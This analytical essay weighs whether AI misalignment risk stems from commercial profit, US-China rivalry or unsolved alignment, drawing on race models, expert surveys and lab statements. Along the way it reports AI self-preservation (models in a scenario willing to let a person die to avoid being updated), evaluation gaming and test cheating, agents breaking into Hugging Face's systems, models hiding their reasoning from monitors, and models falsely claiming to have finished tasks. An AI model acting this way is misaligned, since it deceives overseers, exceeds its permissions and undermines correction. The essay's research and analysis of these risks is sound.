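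Military races do not need a market, and they are harder to stop than commercial ones because a government can order every company in its territory to slow down, but no one can give that order to two governments. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, has observed that deterrence is a strategy for reducing "attacks, not accidents," so having stronger weapons than a rival does not protect a country from its own mistakes.

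In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity. Assuming that organisations and governments took no extra measures, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But the definition covered developers and states competing for "strategic or economic advantage", so the ratings don't show how much of the danger comes from the pursuit of profit. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) identifies fear of falling behind as one reason participants in a laboratory experiment chose unsafe development.

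### The United States and China

The rivalry between the United States and China is the strongest current case for the view that a race needs no profit motive. American officials describe it mainly in terms of power. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects their statements in order to criticise them. The White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", makes global dominance in AI its main goal and calls for removing barriers to innovation. Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused to deal with safety, its people might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." After ordering the armed forces to adopt AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

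Hegseth's remark is unusually direct evidence for this view. He had authority over military AI and was willing to accept more misalignment in exchange for speed because, he said, speed wins. Firms that cut testing to please investors rarely admit it so openly.

This race also involves money. The Action Plan promises economic as well as military benefits, and technology lobbyists have cited China when arguing against state regulation of AI.

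A race between states is not inevitable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every economically important field. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys. If the states are closely matched and fear losing to each other more than they fear losing control, both race. As the harm they fear from losing control grows, a joint pause becomes stable, but each state has to trust the other to keep to it. If that harm is great enough, pausing is in a state's interest whatever its rival does.

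In the 2013 model's terms, a government that comes to fear disaster more has lower enmity, because the bottom of the fraction has grown. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is rising, citing expert warnings and opinion polls, but they concede that the room for a moratorium still seems limited. They also find an intermediate case in which the leading state is frightened enough to pause, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technologies, similarly concludes that a hostile state close behind the leader cuts corners to gamble for an advantage.

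Others argue that governments misjudge their interests when they race. The usual case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, partly because one country's choice affects the other's. If racing makes an opponent more likely to race, a government that speeds up has to count the extra danger from its opponent's haste as well as its own.

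In September 2026, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) described the US and Chinese governments as each seeing the other as the problem. Later that month, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Talks and an incident channel might reduce suspicion, but neither limits how fast anyone develops AI.

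### Is the race with China real?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think that "race" is mostly a bad metaphor for the competition with China. The race to the Moon ended when someone got there, but competition in military AI has no such end, because both countries will keep accumulating capabilities and a temporary lead brings only a temporary advantage. They argue that the only way to win for good would be to use the lead to conquer or permanently disable the other country, and that officials who want this should say so.

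A lead is also hard to keep because competitors can learn from the leader's work. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. An American company that speeds up may therefore speed up its Chinese competitors too.

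Leaks can make the race safer or more dangerous. If rivals soon copy whatever the leader builds, losing matters less, so enmity should fall and developers should be more careful. But copying also keeps the competitors close together, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a small lead makes a race dangerous. If the lead and the enmity both halve, the leader's safety in that model does not change. Arbel and Tokson are right that the prize may be smaller than politicians think, but this makes the race safer only if politicians come to believe it.

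They worry about those beliefs themselves, because talk of a race can create one. When one country invests in AI to defend itself, the other may see a threat and invest more, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. The resulting race would add to the risk of misalignment even if there was nothing lasting to win, because people would be giving up safety to stay ahead.

AI that speeds up AI research is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson, because it could turn a short lead into a large one. They reply that returns on research usually diminish and that chips and electricity would limit progress. If they are wrong, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines a scenario in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months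 at full speed, but progress accelerates so sharply that the first half takes about 15 months. A rival three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished.

Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race with China gives companies a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. If so, the rivalry is partly an excuse for decisions that companies make for money.

### How much of the prize is money

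People who blame profit can accept that any valuable prize could start a race and still argue that most of the prize in today's industry is money. A company that falls behind loses customers immediately, while any losses from a war with China are remote and shared with the rest of the country.

Gan's economic model gives some support to this reply. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. One of them will win a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three own, but when deciding how fast to go, each counts only a third of the danger its own research adds.

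| | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| A lottery awards the prize, so speed does not help | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Replacing the contest with a lottery removes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that a common rule would remove, or about 91%. But the share of the reduction that comes from ending the contest depends on which change is made first. If each company first had to count all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33% with the contest still in place, and ending the contest would then account for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

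These numbers can't show that companies are racing for money. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies raced at the assumed speed. The exercise does show that, at least in this model, impatience and neglect of the danger to others wouldn't make companies race this fast without a reward for getting there first. Gan calls that reward commercial, but the equations would be the same if the companies were competing for glory.

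A better argument for the importance of profit is that someone has to pay for the teams and capabilities that Armstrong and colleagues take as given in their 2013 model. OpenAI's history suggests that even founders who set out to beat a rival may come to rely on investors who expect a return. Investors have also backed several companies at once, which keeps the leaders close together. So profit can make a race more dangerous even if none of the people running the companies care about money.

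Without that money, fewer companies would be able to compete, but governments might take their place. Suppose two companies are 0.1 apart with an enmity of 0.5, and two governments are 0.2 apart with an enmity of 1. In both races the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so each has an 80% chance of disaster. The larger gap between the governments would make their race safer, but their greater enmity cancels the benefit. Taking profit out of AI would reduce the danger only if the race that followed was less close or less hostile. Hegseth's willingness to accept imperfect alignment is a reason to doubt that it would be less hostile.

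## The view that alignment would be unsolved without any race

People who blame profit and people who blame rivalry both assume that a developer with no one to beat could build a safe system. This is an explicit assumption of the 2013 race model, in which a team that takes full precautions never causes a disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think nobody yet knows what full precautions would be. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that if anyone builds AI that beats the best human at every mental task, the most likely result is that everyone dies.

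Yudkowsky and Soares argue that misalignment comes from the way developers train models. If they are right, it makes little difference whether the developer is a company, a charity or a government.

### From training to unintended goals

Engineers train a modern AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it an enormous number of times, rather than by writing out the rules it follows. They end up with a system they can't fully explain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed." Developers choose which outputs to reward, but not the inner workings that produce them.

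Training can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are cheerful, and 60% of the cheerful answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. Training rewards only correctness, and each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to how often it is correct. After one round, 60% of the answers are cheerful, and after two rounds about 69% are.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied this effect in a small simulated system. Every run used the same reward, but the runs varied in how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. The trait's frequency closely followed the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which a trait spreads according to its correlation with success. A trait that no action displayed at the start could not spread. This supports the idea that training selects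 whatever correlates with a high score, but a trait in a simulation is very different from a goal in a powerful AI system.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page on their book's website, that an AI trained to do a task need not care about the task itself. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might instead prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner, any of which could get the barn painted. These preferences would lead to different behaviour if the AI became much smarter or could change its surroundings.

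Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with human evolution, which selected people for having descendants without giving most of them a drive to have as many as possible. When sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of children, hardly anyone tried to. In an online poll, they asked people to imagine paying $1 so that a million children would each carry one of their chromosomes, which is genetically equivalent to about 21,739 children. About 49% of the more than 1,500 respondents refused, though Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously. A bigger weakness of the analogy is that evolution had no engineer watching for unwanted drives and changing the process to remove them.

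The barn example also doesn't show that the wrong goal is likely. An AI that simply wanted to paint barns red would do well in training too. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* raises this objection, asking why training wouldn't produce the intended goal when that goal also earns a high reward. *Alignment will happen by default* goes further, arguing that models are already more or less aligned with their developers' intentions. Its main evidence is that the models have stayed "really nice and somewhat naive" even as developers trained them harder.

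One answer is that a flawed score favours a model that pursues the score over one that pursues the intended goal. If some of the tests used to grade a programming model are wrong, a model that tries to pass the tests will outscore one that tries to write correct code. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a model may have a concept of goodness but deny that this concept must drive its behaviour. A model can behave well by playing a good character without being good, just as it can play a sea captain without being one.

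### Why tests don't settle the matter

In the coin game, researchers exposed the agent's wrong goal by moving the coin. They had only a few possible goals to consider, and the agent could not detect that it was being tested. The most capable models today have many more possible goals, and they can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested will have identical test records if the second recognises every test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) concludes that in such cases no finite amount of behavioural evidence can tell the two apart. The second model does not have to be scheming. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has merely adapted to the quirks of its tests from one that changes its behaviour to serve a different objective,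 and notes that the two look the same during testing.

Engineers can trust a bridge even though no finite number of tests can prove that it will stand. A bridge does not respond to being inspected, and engineers have a theory that relates the loads they have tested to those they haven't. AI developers lack such a theory, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. This possibility has already hindered evaluation. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

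The limit applies only to evidence from behaviour, and researchers can also look inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which altering a model's internal activity made it act more as it would in ordinary use. Such methods might eventually distinguish the two models with identical records. For now, "alignment is not solved," according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute.

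Yudkowsky and Soares judge models by what they do in unusual situations, since friendly and unfriendly goals would both produce helpful behaviour in ordinary ones. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they cite an invented scenario in which nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person, or let one die, to avoid being updated, or at least acted as if they were. They also cite chatbots that fed users' delusions but called such behaviour harmful when asked about it in general terms. These cases show that a model can know what its developers want and still not do it, but they don't rule out a commercial cause. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, partly because companies train these models with the aim of "marketing a friendly chatbot to users."

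### A public laboratory with the same problem

In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an international laboratory with no shareholders and no competitors could not build superintelligence safely. They compare it to a team of alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold even if they worked together and all agreed on a plan. If they are right, neither profit nor rivalry is the main cause of misalignment risk.

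They also doubt that such a laboratory would be careful. Its director would have to reject thousands of research proposals, probably for decades, while scientists promised cures for cancer and great wealth. At Chernobyl, three attempts at a test had failed, and another failure would have been embarrassing. The operators went ahead with a fourth attempt, which destroyed the reactor. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on its fatal flight in 1986 after several postponements, a decision they attribute partly to managers who thought their job was to launch shuttles. Neither group was trying to get ahead of a competitor at the time. If institutions take risks like these without a rival, ending the race would not guarantee good testing.

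This argument differs from the one about alchemists, and it gives less support to the claim that the difficulty is technical. If the danger at a public laboratory comes from managers who feel pressed to approve the next step, then pressure is part of the problem, whether or not it comes from a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the race is harmful, and in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, they call for a worldwide halt to it. They expect that if OpenAI shut down, another company or country would build the dangerous system instead, as people who blame rivalry would also predict. They depart from the bridging argument by arguing that even if everyone stopped competing, nobody should build superintelligence with anything like the knowledge that developers have now.

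### Pachocki's essay

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026, a few days after the company released its GPT-6 Astra model. His description of the technical problem is similar to Yudkowsky and Soares's. Developers need models to apply the values they learned in training to situations that training didn't cover, and Pachocki writes that developers have no satisfactory theory of when this will happen. He thinks they are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI.

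He describes two ways of training models to behave well, each with a weakness. Developers can reward behaviour that follows a set of written principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average but can fail in unfamiliar situations. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other values they had learned. Developers can also draw on the good conduct described in the text a model first learned from. But if they then train the model hard enough on difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to favour whatever achieves the goal.

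Because neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out before they answer. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so a model gains nothing by disguising it. Pachocki reports that the technique is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

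He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Pachocki's essay is good evidence that the problem is technical and that every developer has it. But his conclusion is about speed. He says OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, though he doesn't necessarily think greatly accelerating such research is the right choice for researchers as a group. He is describing a collective-action problem that includes his own company.

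### A worry older than the companies

The fear of losing control of AI predates competition between today's companies. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing, who died in 1954. Alexander makes the same point about the people now running the companies. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and Amodei did not work in the technology industry.

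This history is good evidence against the accusation that executives invented the danger, but weaker evidence that the danger would exist without a race. People in 2013 could have been worried because they expected companies or countries to compete one day. Amodei had that worry by 2017, when he said in an interview that developers might compete to be first and neglect safety.

That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI, which was still a charity. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent a catastrophic arms race. He later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. So Alexander's history shows that people feared the technology before there was an industry, and that some of them feared the race almost as early.

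Risk estimates from researchers outside the companies also don't separate the risk caused by the race from the risk that would exist without it. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Their answers concern the world as it is, with a race under way. Measuring how much they blame the race would require also asking them to estimate the risk without one.

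### The risk with and without a race

The part of the risk that the race accounts for is the chance of catastrophe with the race minus the chance if developers built the same kind of system with no rival to fear. Someone must still build the system in both cases, because if "without a race" meant that nobody built it, the risk would disappear whatever had caused it.

The figures below are invented, and in both cases the chance of catastrophe with a race is 40%.

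| | With a race | Without a race | Risk due to the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra care catches most faults | 40% | 10% | 30 points, or 75% of the total |
| Extra care catches few faults | 40% | 36% | 4 points, or 10% of the total |

Suppose that in both cases training has an 80% chance of producing a dangerously misaligned system, with or without a race. Developers in a hurry miss the misalignment 50% of the time, which gives the 40% risk. In the first case, a developer with no rival misses it 12.5% of the time, so the risk falls to 10%. In the second, a developer with no rival misses it 45% of the time, so the risk is 36%.

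The race causes none of the misalignment in this example, but it accounts for three-quarters of the risk in the first case. So Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about how training produces unintended goals but wrong that the race matters little. To defend that conclusion, they also need their claim about testing to hold for a patient developer as well as a hurried one.

The technical difficulty accounts for all of the risk in both cases, because there would be no catastrophe if developers knew how to train an aligned system. This doesn't contradict the 75%, because the two shares can add up to more than 100%. Some catastrophes need both an unsolved problem and a developer in too much of a hurry to notice it. Either solving the problem or ending the race would prevent these catastrophes, so they count toward both shares.

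People can observe only the world with a race, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. Proof that a company skipped a test would fit either row of the table, because the test might or might not have found the fault. Even in the second row, 4 percentage points is a large reduction in the chance of a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares would put both numbers much higher than either row does, but someone who shared their pessimism could still have good reason to want the race to end.

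### Whether more time would help

The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that alignment research needs time. If a technical problem takes ten years to solve and a race allows three, the race is part of the reason it is still unsolved when someone builds the system. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued early on for taking delay seriously. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she contrasted delay with the plan of building a safe machine before someone else builds a dangerous one, and thought not building the dangerous machine at all was an obvious option to consider. Pachocki also wants developers to coordinate on slowing down when they need time to build confidence in their safety methods.

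How much extra time would help depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of solving it in any given year. Three years would give them a 27% chance and ten years a 65% chance, so ending the race would make a great difference. If the yearly chance is only 1%, three years would give them a 3% chance and ten years about 10%. They would probably fail either way, and even fifty years would give them only about a 40% chance.

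The counter-reply is that extra time may not solve the problem, or that a slowdown may not provide the right kind of time. More years of alchemy would not have produced gold. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of it from lead in particle accelerators, but only after learning what atoms are. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that much of what researchers learn from today's models will not carry over to superintelligence, especially if AI systems start redesigning themselves. In that case, researchers could spend a ten-year pause studying current models and still not know how to align a superintelligence.

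Pachocki gives another reason why a pause might achieve less than expected. He writes that alignment progress has been "very intertwined with general AI progress." Training models on human feedback was both a safety technique and the key to the first useful AI assistants, and nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning until models began reasoning in writing. If the next safety method also depends on a more capable model, a pause in building such models would delay it.

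This is a better argument against stopping than against slowing down. A slower industry would still produce new models, and researchers would have longer to study each one before the next arrived. They might also get help from the models. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses a plan to control early AI systems, even ones with somewhat alien motives, well enough to use their work in making the next generation safe. A few extra months could be very valuable at that stage. But the plan works only if people can trust, or at least check, the safety research an imperfectly aligned system produces.

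A race can also affect what researchers work on, which matters as much as how long they have. The commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* mentions the danger of a "race to the bottom on monitorability", in which companies give up the ability to oversee their models because rivals seem to be doing so. Competition doesn't always push in that direction. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the model's written reasoning from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. Pachocki acknowledges that a secondary motive was to stop other companies from training their own models on it.

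Both sides can cite OpenAI's recent experience. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, partly because of methods the company had long been working on. One would expect this if patient research can solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that developers trained the model to behave better, and that its behaviour reveals little about its underlying goals. Their answer is harder to dismiss because the company's best tool for checking those goals is getting weaker, though Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to repair it.

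Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, concede that an international laboratory would need a ban everywhere else to give its researchers enough time. But they expect the wait to last decades, and they would use it partly to make adult humans more intelligent. If they are right about how long it would take, a slowdown of a year or two would leave developers facing almost the same problem.

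## The view that markets reward alignment

People who trust the market think companies racing for profit are already making models more aligned in order to sell them. A business that pays for a coding assistant wants code that works, and if the assistant cheats on its tests, the business can switch to a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful, and doubt that even a patient developer could align a very capable model.

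### A safety technique that sold chatbots

The best historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he saw it as safety research. He thought researchers would struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems until they had put a basic solution into practice.

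InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. Jan Leike, who took over the team when Christiano left, writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to a model of similar size without that training. In one comparison, people even preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 130 times as large.

Researchers call what a developer gives up to align a model an alignment tax. Leike distinguishes three kinds: the model may perform worse, cost more to develop or reach customers later. For most uses, InstructGPT's performance tax was negative, meaning that alignment made the product better. InstructGPT did incur the other two taxes. Leike guessed that developing it cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, and the work took about nine months, though his team later needed only three. Safety work used money and time,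 as in step 2 of the bridging argument, but OpenAI got a more valuable product in return.

When alignment makes a product worse, competition discourages it. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses. The competing generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and attracted more users, although Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. He thought that even a 10% loss of performance from alignment might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily. The same training can make a product both more and less appealing. A discussion of *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that human feedback makes models more aligned and more popular, but that users often complain when a model refuses a request.

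When customers buy a product because of a safety technique, their purchases can also speed up the race between AI companies. One reader told Christiano that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF, and that it had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training it on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect.

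### Rinehart's race towards alignment

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the argument to newer models. He disputes the claim that AI companies are racing to the bottom on safety. He says they are racing towards more alignment, because the pressure to release new models also creates "powerful incentives to build better alignment tools."

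His main example is an automated auditor called Petri. One AI system puts a model through realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, flattery or sabotage, and another scores the model's behavior, which gives engineers a number to try to improve. Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was considerably more aligned on this measure than Opus 4, released that May. Google's and OpenAI's models also improved, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike had written an internal memo about his worries earlier in the year, and he was surprised by how well simple changes to the training data worked.

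These results count against the idea that competition must make models steadily less aligned, but they are weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. Many people at these companies would presumably work on alignment even if it didn't increase sales. Rinehart also calls Elon Musk's company xAI "a different story altogether." Since xAI competes with the same rivals for many of the same customers, market pressure alone can't explain why the others improved.

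Rinehart takes his broader argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought people can't know in advance what will be safe and have to search for it. Wildavsky favored resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and learn from them, over trying to prevent every harm beforehand. Each correction makes the next one easier. On this reasoning, a company that stops building models because the next one might be dangerous gives up the knowledge it needs to manage the danger.

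Market pressure works well for mistakes people can survive and learn from, but it is much less reassuring if the first mistake is a catastrophe. Rinehart concedes that there is no guarantee misalignment will keep falling as models become more capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are more aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small to offset the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often, but people trust it with work where each failure does four times the damage, the expected harm doubles.

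### Why a company might fear winning badly

A company would also suffer from a disaster itself, which gives it a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on customers. In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a simple model of companies competing to build the first human-level AI. In the model, a company that cuts safety work is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. Ord argues that very low safety is therefore unlikely to be an equilibrium, a situation in which no company could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

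*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018) sets out a similar model that helps explain why. Suppose two companies each have a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance that their AI will be safe if they win. Each values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. One company can raise its chance of winning to 55% by lowering the chance that its AI will be safe to 87%. Its expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.675 to 0.681, so the cut in safety is worthwhile for the company.

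A cut in safety hurts a company more the lower safety already is. If both companies start with only a 10% chance of safe AI, the same cut of three percentage points would lower the company's payoff from 0.075 to 0.061, because it would give up almost a third of its chance of success for slightly better odds of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model gives a more pessimistic result because it excludes luck, so a developer that was certain to lose the race can become certain to win by cutting safety very slightly.

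But safety can be well above zero and still be far too low. In a simple model, two companies divide their effort between speed and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of the total effort spent on speed, and its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins is the share of its own effort spent on safety. If each thinks a rival's success is half as good as its own, both spend 80% of their effort on safety, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If each thinks a rival's success is worthless, both spend 67%, and the chance of disaster is 33%. Few people outside the companies would accept either risk, even though both companies spend most of their effort on safety.

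Ord suggests that the companies would do better to draw lots to decide who drops out, or to enforce an agreement on just one part of the work, such as publishing their safety research.

Fear of disaster does little to restrain a company that expects its rivals to cause one anyway. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms may keep racing even when they expect AI to do them more harm than good, because staying out would not protect them. Fear also doesn't restrain a company that thinks disaster is very unlikely. According to a discussion of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, if both sides think this and the prize is large enough, both prefer a race to a joint pause.

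The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also disagreed. One thought competition would probably push firms to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was likely. Another view was that developers would want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Since a backlash would hurt careful companies along with the careless one, developers might even set up a jointly owned insurance company to set minimum standards and police one another.

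### Who pays for safety in Tsoy's model

Most businesses that use AI don't build their own models. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. In his example, the firms are travel agencies that use the model as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine, but the provider loses nothing directly.

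The companies care only about profit, and they make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency negotiates its access fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The provider has a reason to invest in safety even though it doesn't pay for accidents. A safer model saves the agencies money, so they are willing to pay more for it.

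Competition gives the agencies an extra reason to invest in safety. Fewer accidents make each booking cheaper to handle, so a safer agency can expand and take customers from the others. Because many of its new customers have only switched agencies, the industry as a whole gains less than that agency does. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the combined profits of the agencies and the provider.

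Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make chatbots safer. The figures below follow from Tsoy's formulas. They assume that the agencies' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), that the agencies do some of the safety training themselves, and that doubling the training halves the accident costs that training can prevent. The amount of training that two competing agencies choose is set to 100.

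| Safety training behind each chatbot | Two agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the agencies choose | 100 | 83 |
| Amount that would maximise combined profits | 87 | 54 |
| Amount that would be best for companies and customers together | 115 | 86 |

With five agencies, the gap between the first two rows is wider, which is the effect of competition on safety spending. But each agency also has fewer customers, so it saves less by preventing accidents and invests less overall. The last row includes what customers gain from cheaper and better services but leaves out the direct harm they suffer in accidents.

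The provider may invest too little because it pays the full cost of its training before negotiating but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription and have the same bargaining power as the provider. Suppose also that 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agencies' own, because they suit the agencies' work less well. The provider will then use only a quarter as many examples as would maximise combined profits. All the agencies would gain if they jointly paid for more examples, but each negotiates separately. Making the provider liable for some of the agencies' existing accident costs would not help, because the provider would raise its fees to match.

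If the agencies make up the difference themselves, the chatbots are no less safe, but safety costs more because every agency repeats work that the provider could have done once. The danger is greater if the agencies leave all the training to the provider. If it then invests too little, every chatbot that uses its model is less safe.

Tsoy makes a good case that profit can pay for preventing everyday errors, and he explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. But he assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, so a problem like DALL·E 2's can't arise. The competition that encourages safety in his economic model is between travel agencies, while the bridging argument is about the companies that build the AI models. When he considers several providers, their rivalry lowers fees but doesn't change how much they invest in safety. He also leaves out the race, since no provider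 can win by releasing its AI model sooner.

### Faults that customers can and cannot see

Customers can only punish faults they notice. An agency will probably hear about it if its chatbot insults people or invents a refund policy. It is much less likely to discover misbehavior that occurs once in a hundred thousand conversations, or only when the chatbot has access to something valuable.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes faults of both kinds. It is based mainly on using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for unusually difficult work. The models often stopped before finishing a large task, claimed to have completed it and played down what they had left out. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted they had not.

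Faults like these annoy paying customers, and Redwood Research expects companies to fix the obvious ones. It gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will become much less common within a year on tasks of similar difficulty, and a 45% chance that it will almost disappear. It is less hopeful about work that even experts find hard to judge, such as research on how to align more powerful AI. Customers who can't tell good work from work that only looks good will pay for either, and developers with the same problem may reward the wrong one in training. Redwood Research suspects that this is already happening, because models seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself.

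Sometimes customers see a fault and like it, as many did when a 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more flattering.

Rare faults are hard for any one customer to notice. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 uses. A business that uses it 1,000 times a year has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault that year. The business would find it almost impossible to tell this model from one that is ten times safer, so it has little reason to pay more for the safer one. If all customers together use the model 100 million times a day, though, the fault occurs 1,000 times a day. The developer is in a better position to notice, provided it monitors the model's use, but it still has to persuade customers to pay for an improvement they can't see.

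Competition rewards companies for fixing a fault after customers have complained or left. That could be too late for a fault that appears only when the stakes are very high, because it may leave no record until it does great damage.

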